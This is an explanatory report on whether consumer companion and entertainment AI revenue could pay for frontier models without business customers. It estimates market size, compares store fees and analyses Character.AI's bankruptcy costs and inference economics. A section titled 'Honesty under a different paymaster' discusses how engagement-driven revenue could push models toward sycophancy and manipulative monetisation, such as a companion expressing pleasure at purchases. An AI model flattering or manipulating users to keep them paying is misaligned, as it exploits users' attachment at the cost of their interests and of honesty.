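# Could consumer companionship revenue pay for frontier AI without enterprise customers?

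## What is the question, and what does it take to answer it?

Companion AI is software that holds open-ended conversations with a person while playing a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Entertainment AI generates stories, images, music or video for amusement. Companies sell both to individuals, mostly as phone apps, and both run on the same kind of large generative model that businesses use for office work and programming. A few laboratories spend heavily to make the most capable of these models, called frontier models, and businesses are among their main customers. If businesses bought nothing, could individuals' spending on companion and entertainment AI pay for frontier models? And if a laboratory depended on that revenue, would it have reason to make models that flatter, mislead or hold on to their users?

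### Companions, entertainers and assistants

Replika is a clear example of a companion app. New users answer a long survey about what they want and about their mental health, then design a single character, which appears as an animated figure in a room they can decorate. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) records this sequence as part of a screen-by-screen review of Replika and four similar apps. Character.AI gives users a catalogue of characters instead of one. Its app-store description, quoted in *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* (Ariel, 2025), advertises characters ranging from heroes and villains to "unhinged weirdos and loyal sidekicks".

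Hailuo, a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax, counts as entertainment AI. ChatGPT is a general assistant that OpenAI sells for many uses, including companionship.

The category of companion apps has loose borders. Character.AI's owner called the product an "entertainment platform" in its October 2026 bankruptcy papers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), but people go there to talk with characters, so it counts as a companion app. The underlying technology doesn't separate companions from assistants either. The two increasingly run on the same software architectures, according to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), and a companion differs in its relational purpose and in the settings that serve that purpose.

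Companies make money from these products in three ways, often all at once. A subscription is a flat monthly or yearly fee. In-app purchases are small one-off payments. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined have an in-app currency, which users can spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. Advertising brings in money from users who pay nothing. HiWaifu, one of the five, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. Character.AI started with subscriptions, added advertising in mid-2025 and introduced in-app purchases in early 2026.

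### Making a model and running it

Training is the computation that produces a model. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time a user sends a message or asks for a picture. A company pays for training before it has anything to sell. That cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, but inference costs grow with every conversation.

When people talk about what a frontier model cost to train, they often mean only the final training run, which produced the released model. Developers also spend a lot beforehand on small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that never go on sale. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI companies' spending, leaves such experimental runs out when it estimates the cost of a final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI,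 Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They used Epoch AI's own estimates for OpenAI, and stock-market filings plus estimates of training compute for Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

These ratios come from only three companies, have wide error bars, and rest on figures from 2024 and 2025. If they hold, a company whose revenue just covered its final training runs would need four to ten times as much to cover its R&D computing, before paying researchers or buying data. Consumer revenue therefore has to cover all R&D spending.

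There are cheaper ways to get a good model. Denain and Wu argue that a company some distance behind the frontier should be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders' publications or training on their models' output, though their three cases support this only weakly. It is even cheaper to download a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) another developer has published, and adapt it with a smaller round of training. Character.AI ended up doing this, as its chief executive told the bankruptcy court. A company can run a popular companion app this way as long as someone else keeps paying for the underlying models. Paying for frontier models out of companion revenue is a much harder test.

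### Where a subscriber's $10 goes

When someone pays $10 a month for a companion app on an iPhone, the $10 is consumer spending, and the share Apple passes on to the developer is net revenue. On Apple's standard terms, that share is 70%, or $7, less tax, during the subscriber's first year. It rises to 85% after a year of paid service, according to Apple's *Auto-renewable subscriptions*. Apple says members of its small business programme get 85% from the first day.

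The store's share depends on the store, the country and the payment method, and rates changed considerably during 2026. Apple cut its standard rate in China to 25% in March, AppleInsider reported, and set its rate in the European Union at 26% from October 1 (Apple, 2026). Google lowered its service fee on auto-renewing subscriptions to 10% from June 30, beginning with the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area (Google, 2026). Developers there who use Google's billing system pay another 5%, according to Engadget's *Google ends its 30 percent app store fee*. Google says the service fee applies even when the user pays another way.

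| How the subscriber pays | Store's share | Left from $10, before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Apple in-app purchase, standard terms, first year | 30% | $7.00 |
| Apple in-app purchase, standard terms, later years | 15% | $8.50 |
| Apple in-app purchase, European Union, first year | 26% | $7.40 |
| Apple in-app purchase, China, first year | 25% | $7.50 |
| Google Play with Google's billing (US, Britain, EEA) | 15% | $8.50 |
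| Google Play with other billing (US, Britain, EEA) | 10% | $9.00, less the payment processor's fee |
| The developer's own website | none | $10.00, less the payment processor's fee |

Subscription Insider's *Apple Proposes 15% Year-One Link-Out Fee, 10% on Subscription Renewals* reports that Apple has proposed taking 15% in the first year and 10% on renewals when American users follow a link out of an app and pay on the web, and that the games company Epic plans to challenge this.

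Estimates of an app's revenue differ in whether they include store fees. Appfigures, the analytics firm for which Ariel writes, excludes the fees unless it states otherwise, while other estimates count all consumer spending. For the same payment on a first-year iPhone subscription, the figure with fees is 43% larger than the figure without them. Estimates from app-store data also leave out revenue that arrives some other way, which for Character.AI would include web subscriptions and advertising. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, an account of the company's court filings, that the web subscription money came through the payment company Stripe and the advertising money came by bank transfer.

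The developer first pays for inference out of the $7. Every subscriber pays the same $10, but one who chats for two hours every evening costs far more to serve than one who chats only on Sundays. Free users' messages also cost money to answer, and subscription revenue has to cover whatever advertising does not. Sacra, an investor-research site, describes inference as Character.AI's dominant cost. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving users.

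Support, safety and marketing are also costs, and a company can't easily drop them. After Disney hired away most of Character.AI's staff in October 2026, six of the 18 people left on the payroll worked on keeping the platform safe. Marketing has to replace the subscribers who leave as well as find new ones. Colin Adams, Character.AI's chief executive during the bankruptcy, credited the growth of its subscriptions to "increased marketing and other efforts" in a sworn declaration, which Rijo (2026) covers in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Companies can have legal costs too. Character.AI's main bank account received insurers' reimbursements for settlements.

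The money left after these deductions is available for research. It might be a few dollars a month per subscriber, or it might be zero or negative. The laboratory breaks even if this amount, multiplied by the number of subscribers, equals or exceeds its R&D spending.

### Three meanings of companionship revenue

People who disagree about whether companionship could pay for frontier AI may simply have different pools of money in mind.

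The narrowest pool is the revenue of dedicated companion and entertainment products, such as Replika's subscriptions and Character.AI's advertising. It's the easiest to count, since nearly every dollar comes from someone who wanted company or amusement. But the total makes the case look stronger than it is, because many firms share it. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025. Each firm would have to pay for a frontier model from its own revenue, unless one came to dominate or several combined their research.

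The money people pay for companionship from general assistants is a larger and much less clearly defined pool. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with a chatbot, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. Some treated ChatGPT as a confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. According to earlier studies they cite, about a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion, and about a tenth of Replika users turn to it for practical purposes.

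A subscription receipt doesn't record what the subscriber wanted. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) describes how the AI company xAI added companion characters to the iPhone app of its assistant, Grok, in July 2025, for people who already subscribed to Grok or to the premium tier of the social network X. One payment then bought a companion and an assistant, and for some users extra features on X. Estimating companionship revenue therefore requires deciding how much of each payment to count.

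Survey estimates of companionship use can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 11.8% of the chatbot users surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots in a multiple-choice question. When the same people described the relationship in their own words, 51.0%, more than four times as many, used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". The best measure would probably be how many subscribers would cancel if the assistant stopped being good company, but neither question measures that. Any figure for this pool should therefore be given as a range, along with the rule used to produce it.

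The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), an official document from Virginia, concludes that for policy purposes it is not meaningful to separate "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design. That seems right for harms, but the distinction is still useful for revenue because a company that sells only companionship has no income from homework help or programming to fall back on.

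The widest pool is all consumer revenue, meaning everything AI companies earn from individuals' use of their products, whatever the purpose. It includes both narrower pools, so if it could not pay for frontier models, companionship revenue could not either. If it could, a laboratory could do without business customers, but companionship revenue alone might still not be enough.

### What independence means

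Here, a laboratory is independent of enterprise demand if its consumer revenue covers its R&D and all its other costs year after year, with no sales to businesses and nobody making up a standing shortfall. Investors may pay for the start, and more or less have to, since training comes before sales, but the laboratory must be able to carry on after they stop.

A parent company's profits from other products don't count either. After Character.AI's bankruptcy, Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media argued that many AI companies bear the same kind of costs. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of his argument, the larger companies differ in that they have repeatedly raised new cash or, in the case of Meta and Google, can subsidise AI products with advertising revenue. Google could fund a companion app for decades from its search profits, so the app's survival wouldn't show whether companionship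 revenue can cover its costs.

This report counts money from advertising inside a companion or assistant product as consumer revenue, even though advertisers are businesses, because it depends on individuals choosing to spend time in the product. It excludes advertising on web search pages. Licence fees are business sales even when the seller is a companion company, so Disney's offer to license some of Character.AI's technology does not count as consumer revenue.

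### Honesty under a different paymaster

The other half of the question concerns the model's behaviour. An honest model does not mislead people about the world, themselves or what it is. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Manipulation is influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

It may matter who pays. A business that buys an AI model for programming can test the code, but someone who buys companionship has no such check, because the product is largely how the conversation feels, and a flattering reply may feel better than a true one. The company also earns more when people stay longer or buy more, which gives it some reason to prefer whatever keeps them there. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) warns of "manipulative monetization", in which companies profit by exploiting users' drive to form relationships.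 In Replika, for instance, Rauh and colleagues found that the user's companion stood in the background of the subscription screen and expressed pleasure when the user bought something for it.

The link is not automatic. Subscribers who feel cheated can leave, and a business customer may well want a model that keeps its own customers hooked. The strength of the pressure depends partly on how the company charges. Whether the behaviour is in the interface or the model also matters. A designer can shrink the button that declines a subscription, and enlarge it again in an afternoon, without touching the model. Flattery that results from training is harder to remove, and may carry over if the laboratory sells the same model for other uses.

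Deciding what counts as manipulation is also difficult. Rauh and colleagues looked for "dark patterns", which they define as interface designs that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, intentionally or not. In the later rounds, two researchers judged each app independently. They usually agreed, but some of their disagreements were about when ordinary marketing becomes a dark pattern, and one was about a chat message in which a character expressed gratitude after the user made a purchase.

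## How much money do companion apps take in?

Most companion app companies are private and don't publish financial accounts. Estimates for the whole market come mainly from two analytics firms, Appfigures and Sensor Tower, which track in-app sales on Apple's and Google's stores. Their 2026 figures differ by a factor of nearly two, and neither includes web payments.

### Two counts of app-store revenue

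Appfigures defines a companion app as one in which the user talks with premade or user-made characters meant to have a personality. BusinessGhana (2025) reported that Appfigures counted 337 active companion apps in July 2025, including Replika, Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai, and that they had taken in $82 million in the first half of that year, 64% more than a year earlier. Appfigures put revenue for the first half of 2026 at $162.8 million, including $33 million for Zeta, a Korean app for role-play and interactive fiction.

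The 2026 count covers 214 romantic and adult apps, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure. If all 214 would have met the broader 2025 definition, revenue in that wider category at least roughly doubled in a year.

Sensor Tower's estimate is much higher. *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) estimates that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. The 2026 figure was about 8% of the $1.9 billion that all generative AI apps earned on mobile that quarter. DigitalToday (2026), citing Sensor Tower's data, reported that companion revenue had grown about 30% since the previous quarter, faster than revenue from any other kind of generative AI app.

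Much of the gap between the two firms' estimates probably comes from which apps they count. Sensor Tower ranked PolyBuzz and Chai above Zeta by revenue, whereas Appfigures ranked Zeta first. The simplest explanation is that Appfigures' romantic and adult group doesn't include PolyBuzz and Chai, which offer characters of every kind.

Store fees may account for some of the rest. If Appfigures subtracted the fees, as it normally does, and Sensor Tower did not, adding back a fee of 15% to 30% turns $162.8 million into $192 million to $233 million, or $96 million to $116 million a quarter. That would close between a fifth and a half of the gap. But the 2025 article used "revenue" and "consumer spending" almost interchangeably, so it's hard to be sure Appfigures followed its usual practice.

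The two firms also estimate sales from incomplete data using their own models, and their estimates can differ widely. In mid-2025 Appfigures expected companion apps to earn "over $120 million" for the year, which looks low given $82 million in the first half. Sensor Tower's figures imply about $115 million for the last quarter of 2025 alone.

Sensor Tower's category seems to fit this question better, since a companion app can offer a fictional adventurer as well as a girlfriend. Appfigures' total is more useful as a lower bound.

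### Payments outside the stores

Apple doesn't allow pornographic apps, so adult companion products sell largely through their own websites. The biggest known example is Candy.ai. Its owner, EverAI, claims "nine-figure annualized revenue" (at least $100 million) and 50 million users in *How to Pitch the Company to Candidates*, a guide for its recruiters. These figures are unaudited and meant to attract job candidates. If the revenue claim is roughly right, EverAI earns about a sixth as much as Sensor Tower's whole category, though it is largely missing from the store data.

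Public rankings will soon be less helpful for estimating companion app revenue. From October 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz will exclude products designed mainly for adult content from its list of popular AI apps, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026). Moore adds that the change doesn't mean demand has fallen.

Web payments matter for other companion apps too. Zeta's web-only users rose 87% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and users of both the app and the website rose 157%. A customer who uses both can pay on the website.

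Some companion apps disappear from app stores. Apple removed the apps of the companion company Ex-Human, which then sued, according to AppleInsider's *AI startup suing Apple over alleged arbitrary enforcement of App Store rules*. Chen's *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* reports that Talkie, a character app from MiniMax, disappeared from Apple's American store for "technical reasons" but stayed on Google Play. Appfigures also left out apps launched since 2022 that failed to gain traction and later disappeared, though these can't have earned much.

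These figures also leave out advertising. Character.AI was selling about $2.5 million of it a month in 2026, according to Rijo's account of the court papers. Dootchi, a newer role-play app made in China for foreign markets, also combines advertising with subscriptions, according to *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a Chinese review of overseas AI apps. Still, Moore found that essentially all consumer AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions and usage charges. Companion apps probably take in tens of millions of dollars a year from advertising.

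### What individual companies earn

Figures for single companies give a partial check on the totals.

| Product | Latest figure | Yearly rate | Disclosed or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy.ai and YumeAI | "Nine-figure" revenue | $100 million or more | Disclosed by EverAI, unaudited |
| Chai | Over $100 million a year, July 2026 | $100 million | Disclosed by CHAI, unaudited |
| Crack and Kyarapu | Over $8 million a month | About $100 million | Disclosed by Wrtn, unaudited |
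| Zeta | $33 million in the first half of 2026 | $66 million | Estimated by Appfigures |
| Character.AI | Over $5.3 million a month, 2026 | $64 million | Reported after its bankruptcy |
| Replika | $24–30 million a year | $24–30 million | Estimated by Sacra |
| PolyBuzz | Ahead of Zeta in early 2026 | Probably above $66 million | Inferred from Sensor Tower's ranking |
| Talkie | Over 30 million monthly users, July 2026 | No separate figure | Users estimated |

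Chai's owner publishes more figures than most. It announced that its annual recurring revenue (much the same as a run rate for a subscription business) rose from $20 million to $58 million during 2025 (CHAI, 2026). That figure passed $80 million at the end of March 2026 (Chowdhry, 2026), and a July press release put revenue at over $100 million a year (CHAI, 2026). No outside party seems to have audited these numbers, but they are consistent with one another, and Sensor Tower independently ranks Chai near the top.

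Wrtn, a company in Seoul, runs the storytelling apps Crack in South Korea and Kyarapu in Japan. It says the two apps bring in more than $8 million a month from fewer than 500,000 monthly users (Osawa, *An AI Storytelling Startup is On Pace to Generate $100 Million in Annual Sales*). Both apps are near the border between companionship and interactive fiction, as is Zeta, which both analytics firms count.

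Appfigures' figure for Zeta, $33 million in half a year, looks plausible beside what its maker, Scatter Lab, has disclosed. Scatter Lab's sales were about 5.2 billion won, or just under $4 million, in one quarter of mid-2025, according to Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025). The Appfigures figure would mean that quarterly sales had more than quadrupled. The company had been reporting average growth of about 20% a month, which would multiply sales almost ninefold over a year. Japan accounts for part of the rise. DigitalToday (2026) reported that Scatter Lab expected to take in more than 20 billion won there in 2026, roughly $14 million.

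PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports Character.AI's monthly revenue. The only revenue figure for Replika is an estimate by Sacra, which also says the app has about two million monthly users. The accounts of Talkie's owner, a listed company, are a better guide to Talkie's revenue than any count of users.

The dollar figures available for six products or pairs of products add up to about $450 million a year. Including PolyBuzz would bring the total above $500 million. The total mixes gross and net revenue and relies on companies' best months, but it covers only a handful of the several hundred companion apps on sale.

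### A few large apps and hundreds of tiny ones

The top tenth of companion apps took 89% of the revenue in 2025. Appfigures counted 337 apps and $82 million in revenue for the half-year. At that share, about 34 apps would have averaged $2.1 million each, and the other 300 or so about $30,000 each. Only 33 apps had passed $1 million in lifetime consumer spending.

The largest companion companies each seem to take in about $100 million a year, and each has to pay for its own research. EverAI could be an exception, because its nine-figure revenue could be well above $100 million.

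### Prices and paying users

Replika's prices are fairly typical of consumer AI. App Pricing Lab's *Replika* lists monthly subscriptions at $7.99 and $14.99, yearly ones at $49.99 to $69.99, and packs of gems, the app's currency, at $0.99 to $19.99. In *The State of Consumer AI*, Bellomo and Waldock (2026) found a large group of consumer generative AI companies charging under $10 a month and another charging $30 to $50.

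Average revenue per user varies far more than list prices do. Wrtn's two apps earn about $17 a month per monthly user, close to the price of a video-streaming service. CHAI reports an annual run rate of $87 million and two million daily users on its recruitment page, or about $3.60 a month per daily user. Replika earns $1.00 to $1.25 per monthly user, according to Sacra's figures. If Character.AI still had the 20 million monthly users it reported in early 2024, it was earning less than 30 cents from each.

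Wrtn's figure shows that some people will pay for AI fiction as a regular form of entertainment, but the company's users are what Osawa calls "hardcore" anime and game fans in two countries. The $17 figure is therefore not a reliable guide to what the tens of millions of people who use Character.AI or Talkie for free would pay.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for the share of companion users who pay, but Replika's revenue per user gives a rough range. If every subscriber paid $14.99 a month, 7% or 8% of users would have to subscribe to produce Sacra's revenue estimate. If they all chose the cheapest yearly plan, 24% to 30% would. Sales of gems would lower both figures. About 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, according to Bellomo and Waldock, so a larger share of users may pay for Replika, but this comparison depends on one outside estimate of a private company's revenue.

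Published figures for companion apps' revenue per download are inconsistent. Appfigures reported $1.18 per download in 2025, up from $0.52 in 2024. But it also reported that revenue had grown 64% in a year while downloads had grown 88%, to 60 million in the half-year, which would mean that revenue per download fell. Dividing $82 million in revenue by 60 million downloads gives $1.37. A little over a dollar is a reasonable estimate for 2025, but the claim that the figure more than doubled is unreliable. ChatGPT's mobile app earns about $5 per download, judging from a comparison in Ma's report.

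### How long people stay, and how long they talk

Companion apps lose new users faster than dating apps do, according to Sensor Tower findings reported by DatingNews (2026). This may seem surprising, because people who find a partner on a dating app have a reason to leave it. DatingNews suggests that building a rapport with an AI character takes time, whereas a new dating-app user can start swiping at once. The comparison is of users rather than subscribers, and people who have already paid for a companion may well stay longer.

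An app's revenue can change sharply from month to month. In June 2026 it fell 35% at Dootchi, 46% at Dokichat and 83% at Sea Soul, all among the top 15 apps by revenue in Insightrackr's social AI category, according to its *Jun 2026 Top AI Social* (2026). Dootchi's monthly users then rose 55% in July. Users gained through advertising may never pay, so multiplying one good month by twelve can badly overstate what a young app will earn in a year.

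The users who stay spend a lot of time on the apps. Americans spent about 705 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from 580 million a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by DatingNews. They spent 280 million hours on dating and social discovery apps.

Another figure attributed to Sensor Tower is ten times as large, at 6.7 billion American hours in the same quarter, but it is very unlikely to cover companion apps alone. Sensor Tower (2026) projected 36 billion hours for all generative AI apps worldwide in the first half of 2026, so 6.7 billion would be more than a third of an average quarter's total. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), only 3% of American adults, or about eight million people, said they ever use Character.ai. Even if 30 million Americans used some companion app,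 each would have to average two and a half hours a day to reach 6.7 billion hours. The figure would make more sense if it included general assistants such as ChatGPT.

The smaller figure is also plausible by the same test. Eight million people sharing 705 million hours would average about an hour a day each, not far from the 75 minutes that Character.AI once reported as its average.

Companion apps also earn little per hour of use. If all of Sensor Tower's $150 million had come from Americans, they would have paid 21 cents an hour through the app stores. If Americans had instead paid about 38% of it, which is their share of all generative AI app revenue, the figure would be 8 cents.

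### A yearly estimate

An estimate for 2026 has to add web payments and advertising to the store figures. The amounts below are what users and advertisers pay, before the stores deduct any fee.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | $326 million | $600 million | $928 million |
| Web payments | $100 million | $150 million | $464 million |
| Advertising | none | $50 million | $100 million |
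| **Total, rounded** | **$400 million** | **$800 million** | **$1.5 billion** |

The low case doubles Appfigures' half-year figure, assumes that figure already includes store fees, and adds only the minimum that EverAI claims. This total is less than the $450 million that six companies' figures add up to, so it can be right only if some of those companies exaggerate or some of their products don't belong in the category.

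The central case multiplies Sensor Tower's first-quarter figure by four, which assumes no growth after March. That may be too cautious given Chai's progress, though June was a bad month for several apps. The $150 million for the web is EverAI's minimum of $100 million plus a guess of $50 million for everyone else. The advertising figure is Character.AI's $30 million a year plus $20 million for the other apps.

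In the high case, store revenue grows 30% every quarter until December, and web payments add another 50% on top of it. Nobody has published a good count of adult companion sites, so the web figure is the most likely to be far too high or far too low.

In the central case, fees of 15% to 30% on the $600 million of store sales would leave developers with $620 million to $710 million in total.

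## What does companion chat cost to run, and does it pay for itself?

Character.AI spent more on computing in 2026 than it took in from users and advertisers together. The evidence is unusually good for this industry because Colin Adams had to explain the losses to the bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration in October 2026.

### Character.AI's accounts

Computing cost the company $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays figures that 404 Media took from the declaration. From January to August 2026 it cost $56.1 million, or $7.0 million a month. The 32-month total is about $340 million.

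Revenue rose from a low base as the computing bill fell. Rijo reports that subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024, so the company was spending more than $20 on computing for every dollar from subscribers. In August 2026 subscriptions brought in $2.8 million and advertising $2.5 million. It was the company's best month for revenue so far, but it was still making an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million.

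| August 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Advertising | 2.5 |
| Computing (January–August average) | 7.0 |
| Pay and benefits (January–August average) | 2.5 |
| Everything else (the remainder) | 3.8–4.8 |
| Operating loss | 8–9 |

"Everything else" includes lawyers and marketing. Rijo puts computing at 45% of the company's costs. If that share held in August, computing cost $6.0 million to $6.4 million that month, which is still more than revenue.

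Subscriptions and advertising account for the whole $5.3 million, which leaves nothing for in-app purchases. Adams may have counted in-app purchases with subscriptions, or they may have been too small to show.

### About a cent an hour

Adams told the court that the platform had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent about 120 minutes a day on it. If all 12 million used it every day, their use would total 720 million hours a month (12 million × 2 hours × 30 days). Each hour would then cost about 1 cent in computing and bring in about 0.7 cents.

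"Active users" may mean only the people who came on a given day, probably far fewer than 12 million. If a third of the 12 million came each day, the total falls to 240 million hours and both amounts triple. The number of users is also uncertain. *Technical Deep Dive* (2026), from DigitalOcean, a cloud company that ran part of the service, and Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* both put it at about 20 million. Teenagers may explain some of the difference, since Character.AI began shutting them out of open-ended chat in October 2025, but it's unclear whether the 12 million figure dates from before or after that.

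| Assumption | Hours a month | Computing per hour | Revenue per hour | Revenue as a share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million users, all active daily | 720 million | 0.97 cents | 0.74 cents | 76% |
| 12 million users, a third active daily | 240 million | 2.9 cents | 2.2 cents | 76% |
| 20 million users, all active daily | 1,200 million | 0.58 cents | 0.44 cents | 76% |

The last column is the same in every row because the hours cancel out, leaving $5.3 million divided by $7.0 million. A more accurate count of users would change the cost per hour, but revenue would still fall short.

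The middle row looks the most realistic. Sensor Tower estimated that people in the United States spent 705 million hours on all companion apps in one quarter. The higher figure, 720 million hours a month on Character.AI alone, would be three times that rate. It could still be right, because many Character.AI users live outside the United States.

All these figures somewhat overstate the cost of chatting because the computing bill also covers video, experiments and further model training, which Adams's totals don't list separately.

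### Subscribers pay for themselves, free users don't

Across 12 million users, computing cost an average of 58 cents per user a month, and revenue averaged 44 cents. Very few of those users paid anything. At the list price of $9.99 a month, $2.8 million is about 280,000 subscriptions, or 2.3% of users. Discounts and store fees would raise that share a little.

If a subscriber uses five times as much computing as the average user, serving them would cost about $2.90 a month. The subscription brings in $9.99, or $7 after Apple's standard first-year fee, so subscribers would still be very profitable. The 11.7 million free users would each cost more than 50 cents a month and bring in about 21 cents from advertising. On these assumptions, free users cost Character.AI about $3.7 million a month more than they brought in.

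So the accounts aren't evidence that companion chat can't cover its costs. Replika earns at least $1.00 a month per user on Sacra's figures, and Wrtn's two storytelling apps earn about $17. If their users cost as little to serve as Character.AI's, both companies earn enough to cover their computing costs, Wrtn many times over. Character.AI struggled because its enormous audience talked for hours and mostly paid nothing. Sacra similarly concludes that companion companies succeed by charging more or by spending less on each chat.

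### Why long conversations cost more

A companion app has to compute each reply separately, whereas a video-streaming service can send the same film to a million people. The app's costs also rise faster than the number of messages because of how language models work.

A model retains nothing between messages unless the operator stores it. To write a reply, it has to process the character's description, the conversation so far and the newest message, which together are its context. In the Character.AI workload that DigitalOcean describes, a typical request had 5,600 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) and produced a 140-token reply, so the model processed 40 tokens of context for every token it wrote.

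Companion chats are also very long. *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI* (2024), a post by the company's engineers, reports that each new message follows an average of 180 earlier ones. If the model processed the whole history every time, the 180th message would require processing 179 earlier ones, and the whole conversation would require processing about 16,000. Doubling the conversation's length would roughly quadruple that total, to about 65,000. The growth slows only when the history reaches the operator's maximum length and the oldest messages drop out.

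Features that make a companion more appealing tend to increase the cost of running it. An app usually remembers details such as a user's job and their sister's name by inserting them into the context, where the model must process them again. A voice call needs one model to transcribe the user's speech and another to speak the character's replies, in addition to the model that writes them. Safety filters also require computing power.

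Faster replies also cost more to provide. A chip can serve more people at once if each of them waits longer, but chatting is less fun when a character takes ten seconds to answer a joke. Character.AI set limits on how long users could wait for the first word and how slowly the rest could follow, which restricted how many conversations DigitalOcean could run on one server.

### How companies bring the cost down

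Most of the savings come from reusing earlier calculations. When a model processes a token, it calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. Character.AI kept these numbers in memory between messages and sent each user back to the server that held them. Its engineers reported in 2024 that 95% of the needed results were already stored. At that rate, a model given 5,600 tokens of context would need to process only about 280 of them.

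Stored keys and values take up a lot of memory, so the engineers designed their own model to need fewer of them. Five out of six layers could use only nearby text, mostly the last 1,024 tokens, and neighbouring layers shared the same stored keys and values. The model also used a more memory-efficient form of attention, the mechanism that relates one token to others. Together, these changes cut the memory needed more than 20-fold. The engineers also used 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones. They said serving costs had fallen 33-fold in total since late 2022.

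By 2026 the company had switched to adapting open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B from China's Alibaba. This model has 128 specialised parts, called experts, but uses only a few for each token, so it costs much less to run than a model of the same size that uses all its parts.

Character.AI also moved to cheaper chips. With help from DigitalOcean and the chipmaker AMD, its engineers fitted a compressed copy of Qwen3-235B onto four AMD chips instead of eight, so one server could run two copies. They also capped the context at about 33,000 tokens, an eighth of what the model allows, which freed memory for other users. A server handled 91% more requests than servers from other cloud providers had handled on the same workload. AMD's *Character.AI Doubles AI Inference Throughput with AMD* quotes a Character.AI executive who says the cost per token fell by half. AMD and DigitalOcean were advertising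 their products, and these results are for one workload, but the contract that followed was worth at least $10 million a year.

Using a smaller model is simpler, but users may notice. Sacra credits part of Chai's success to its own small models, which cost less per message.

### What Character.AI's users noticed

In May 2026, Character.AI's users were complaining about almost everything the company had done to earn or save money. It had tightened limits on free use, added many advertisements and replaced several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a feedback thread with 1,000 comments, nearly all hostile. One user said the new model felt generic and narrated action but contributed little dialogue. Another found it "way over dramatic". Several forums existed only to protest or to look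 for alternatives.

People who post in such forums aren't typical users, and some of the complaints were about content filters and age checks, which have little to do with computing costs. It also isn't certain that PipSqueak 2 was cheaper to run than the models it replaced. Subscription revenue reached its highest known level three months later, so the anger didn't make sales collapse, though it may have limited how much further the company could go. Someone who feels attached to a character can tell when the model behind it changes, even if the new model does better on standard tests.

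### Will falling prices mend the margin?

Falling computing costs might soon solve this problem. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If Character.AI's computing costs fell that much and nothing else changed, they would drop from $7.0 million a month to about $0.5 million. Its gross margin, counting only computing as a direct cost, would rise from below zero to 90%.

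That would be a large improvement, but the company would still lose $1.5 million to $2.5 million a month. Its other costs were higher than its revenue, so even free computing would not have made it profitable.

Character.AI's history is also a reason for caution. Its engineers reported that serving costs fell 33-fold between late 2022 and mid-2024, or roughly tenfold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's rate. Yet the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, partly because it was still training its own models and partly because people used the product so much.

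Later progress seems to have been much slower. The engineers reported more than 20,000 queries a second in June 2024, which is about 1.7 billion a day if the rate held around the clock. AMD's more recent figure is over a billion a day. Dividing by the computing bills gives about 3,800 queries per dollar in 2024 and 4,300 in 2026. The comparison is rough, since the first rate may be a peak and the second is a minimum. But if it is approximately right, much of the fall in the bill came from lower traffic. Giving up a model designed to be cheap to serve may have cancelled some of the savings from cheaper chips, because the open-weight models of 2024 typically needed eight times as much memory as that model for one part of serving.

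Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of performance on tests, and the cost of good companion chat may not fall at the same rate. The rate varies a lot even among tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Chips aren't necessarily getting cheaper to rent, either. The cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 2026, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. If rental prices don't fall, cheaper answers have to come from better models and software.

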